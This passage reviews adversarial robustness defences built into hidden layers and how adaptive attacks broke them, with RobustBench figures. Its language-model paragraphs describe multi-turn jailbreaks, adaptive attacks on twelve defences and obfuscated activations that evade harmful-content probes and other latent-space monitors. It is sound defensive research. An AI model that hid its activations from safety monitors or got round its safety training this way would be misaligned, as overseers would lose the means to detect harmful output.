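Each of these attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran untargeted attacks at the same budget for *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, and the denoising network's accuracy was below 10%. The blocks seem to give a small but real improvement, but the original percentages do not measure how often an attacker could make the network fail.

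Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler filter, MeanSparse, for networks that have already had adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to a channel's average with the average itself. If the average is 2 and the filter flattens everything between 1.9 and 2.1, a perturbation that moves an activation from 2.00 to 2.08 disappears, but one that moves it from 2.08 to 2.12 changes the output from 2 to 2.12, three times the size of the perturbation. The filter's gradient is zero inside the flat range, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this can mask gradients.

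*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points* (2021) adds a block in which the activations evolve towards a stable resting point, in the hope that small disturbances die out on the way. The table shows how both ideas performed on RobustBench when researchers tested them with more than AutoAttack. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | Same base network without the defence |
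|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on an earlier model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Under stronger attack, the apparent gain from each defence became a small loss. For MeanSparse, the attack used a smooth approximation of the filter. For the stable block, transferring adversarial examples built on the base network was enough. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because his comparison uses only the AutoAttack column.

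Two other defences did much worse. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes nearly useless to an attacker, as intended. The paper reported that roughly half of the attacked images were still classified correctly, but the figure on RobustBench is 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent attack that relies mainly on random search. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trains hidden layers to keep the activations of natural images from different classes far apart. An attacker can still find an image that crosses the gap, and the defence's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.28%.

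#### Training against perturbed activations

Adversarial training can also include attacks on hidden activations. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks trained to withstand changes to the input are still very sensitive to small changes in their hidden activations. Its defence is to continue training these networks on both perturbed activations and perturbed images. The resulting model reaches 49.12% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for a 2018 model with the same architecture trained only on perturbed images. AutoAttack is the strongest attack listed against the 2019 model.

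This defence inside the network produced a measured gain that has lasted, although the two models differ in other details of their training. Better recipes for ordinary adversarial training have since produced larger gains. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reached 58.04% with the same architecture.

Nasir and colleagues apply a related idea to detecting malicious internet traffic. They measure how much an attack changes each hidden layer, give the more vulnerable layers more weight during adversarial training, and attach extra classifiers to hidden layers as an early warning. Their network has only two hidden layers, and the main results cover one-step, iterated and transferred attacks. Those attacks raise the loss at the network's output, but an attacker who knew about the early-warning classifiers would try to deceive them too.

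Damaging perturbations to a language model are quicker to find in its activations than in its input text. An attacker can change text only by swapping whole words or word fragments, which makes the search slow, but activations vary continuously, so a few gradient steps can find a damaging perturbation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) perturbed hidden activations to push a model towards answering a harmful request, then trained the model to refuse despite the perturbation. They report that this protects better against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) than a leading method that trains on adversarial prompts, with far less computation.

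Later tests used a kind of attack that this training had not covered. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences, including latent adversarial training, by having experienced people talk to the defended models over several turns. These people obtained harmful answers to more than 70% of the requests in a standard test set, although automated attacks with a single prompt had succeeded in under 10% of cases against the same kinds of defence.

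Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences for language models, succeeding over 90% of the time against most of them. One of the twelve, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to disrupt its own hidden activations when it begins to produce harmful text. Attacks on language models have no equivalent of the pixel budget, since a harmful request can take any wording. Training on small changes to activations covers only some of the ways a prompt can change them.

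### Detectors that read hidden activations

A detector is meant to recognise attacked inputs without changing the network's answer. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small classifier to a hidden layer and trained it to tell clean activations from attacked ones. Other detectors measure how far the activations of the last hidden layer lie from those of ordinary images of the predicted class. These methods found most examples made by standard attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection.

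Carlini and Wagner (2017) gave the attacks such a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The attacker adds a second term to the objective and lowers

J(x′, t) + λ · s(x′),

where t is the wrong class and s is the detector's estimate that the image is adversarial. With objectives suited to each design, they bypassed all ten detectors they examined, including those that read hidden layers. Some still forced the attacker to use larger perturbations. A single late layer is a weak place for a detector in any case, as Sabour and colleagues' matched images had already shown.

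Detectors for language models have the same problem. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) attacked linear probes, detectors of unusual activations and detectors that use sparse autoencoders. Against probes for harmful content, their attacks could often reduce the share of harmful cases detected from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. Hiding activations sometimes reduced a model's performance, for example at writing database queries. A detector may therefore limit what an attacker can achieve even when it can't catch every attack.

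### A defence that combined layers and resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence drew on the finding that an attack on one layer leaves the class readable in most others. If the network combines predictions from many layers by vote, an attacker should have to make them all wrong at once, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected to require a visible change to the picture.

The defence first makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the smaller ones to the original size and stacks all four into one input with 12 colour channels. It also adds random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this with human vision, in which tiny eye movements constantly shift the image on the retina and sharpness varies across the visual field.

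Linear classifiers then read a class from several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that one layer cannot dominate, as it could in a plain average. Suppose three layers give these scores for "dog" and "car":

| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C, under attack | 0 | 20 |

The averages are 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so one fooled layer is enough to make the answer "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives (0, −3), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is zero for both classes here. Finally, it takes a value below the top one for each class, such as the second highest, which gives 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so "dog" wins. The idea comes from a type of auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so an extreme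 bid has less influence on the outcome.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their ResNet152-based model, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, above every model on the leaderboard.

#### The corrected evaluation

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its authors' released code. The defended model kept an accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, in line with the results published with the code. Two checks then indicated that AutoAttack was missing adversarial perturbations that existed.

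One check plotted the loss for small changes to an image. The plot was full of sharp spikes, which trap an attack that follows the gradient. Most of the spikes disappeared when the researchers held the random steps fixed. The other check replaced the final layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack should have found one every time, but did so in only 60% of cases.

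CrossMax masks gradients as well. Only one layer supplies the value used for a class, and a small change to the image can change which layer that is. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues attacked the version with a plain average and tested the altered images on the full defence. They also averaged out the randomness and ran the attack for longer. None of these techniques was new. The best results reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The sample was small, with 100 images per dataset and ten repeated runs, but the drop is far larger than the variation between runs.

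An earlier version of this evaluation contained a serious error, which Fort discovered. That version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each new perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could be ten times larger than allowed. For the corrected version, the researchers saved the final images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data. They could not test the paper's strongest models, including those with adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

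#### Why interpretable gradients were not proof

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based part of their case for the defence on how attacks against it looked. When they changed an image to raise the network's score for a class, the changes resembled that class. They proposed that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often look meaningful too, so the resemblance seemed a good sign.

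Robust networks tend to have interpretable gradients, but a network can have them without being robust. If following the gradient for many large steps produces a cat-like picture, visible features influence the score. But a different, tiny change might also alter the answer, and an attacker needs only one such change. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that produced interpretable perturbations but had low robustness under adaptive attacks.

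The multi-resolution method can also make perturbations look meaningful without a robust model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks built as a sum of patterns at several resolutions look interpretable by default, and they used this to generate recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models, which are not robust. How the pictures look therefore depends partly on how the researcher searches for them.

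### What adversarial training changes in the layers

Adversarial training can produce a recognisable thresholding step in a network's first layer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) reports that only three of the 32 first-layer filters were active in a robust network for handwritten digits. Each rescaled the image and set low values to zero. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 0.3) outputs zero for a black background pixel even after an attacker has raised it by 0.3. This works because the digit images are almost entirely black and white. In a photograph, the same cut-off would destroy most of the shading.

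Networks trained on photographs still show a related effect. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the filters of 71 robust models with those of ordinary models of the same designs. The filters differed most in the first convolutional layer and in the deepest layers. First-layer filters in robust models could partly remove perturbations, regardless of architecture. Across the network, robust models had more varied filters with fewer weights near zero. This comparison shows where the weights differ, but not how much each difference contributes to robustness, which Bakiskan and colleagues measured through partial training.

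After adversarial training, later features depend less on texture and more on shape, and people find late-layer metamers easier to recognise. People also often misread the images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, which also suggests this shift. However, the change is incomplete. Amini and colleagues argue that fragile features persist after adversarial training, and that their filter, MeanSparse, helps most in early layers. They measured this early-layer advantage before the stronger attack on MeanSparse appeared on RobustBench, so some of it could be gradient masking.
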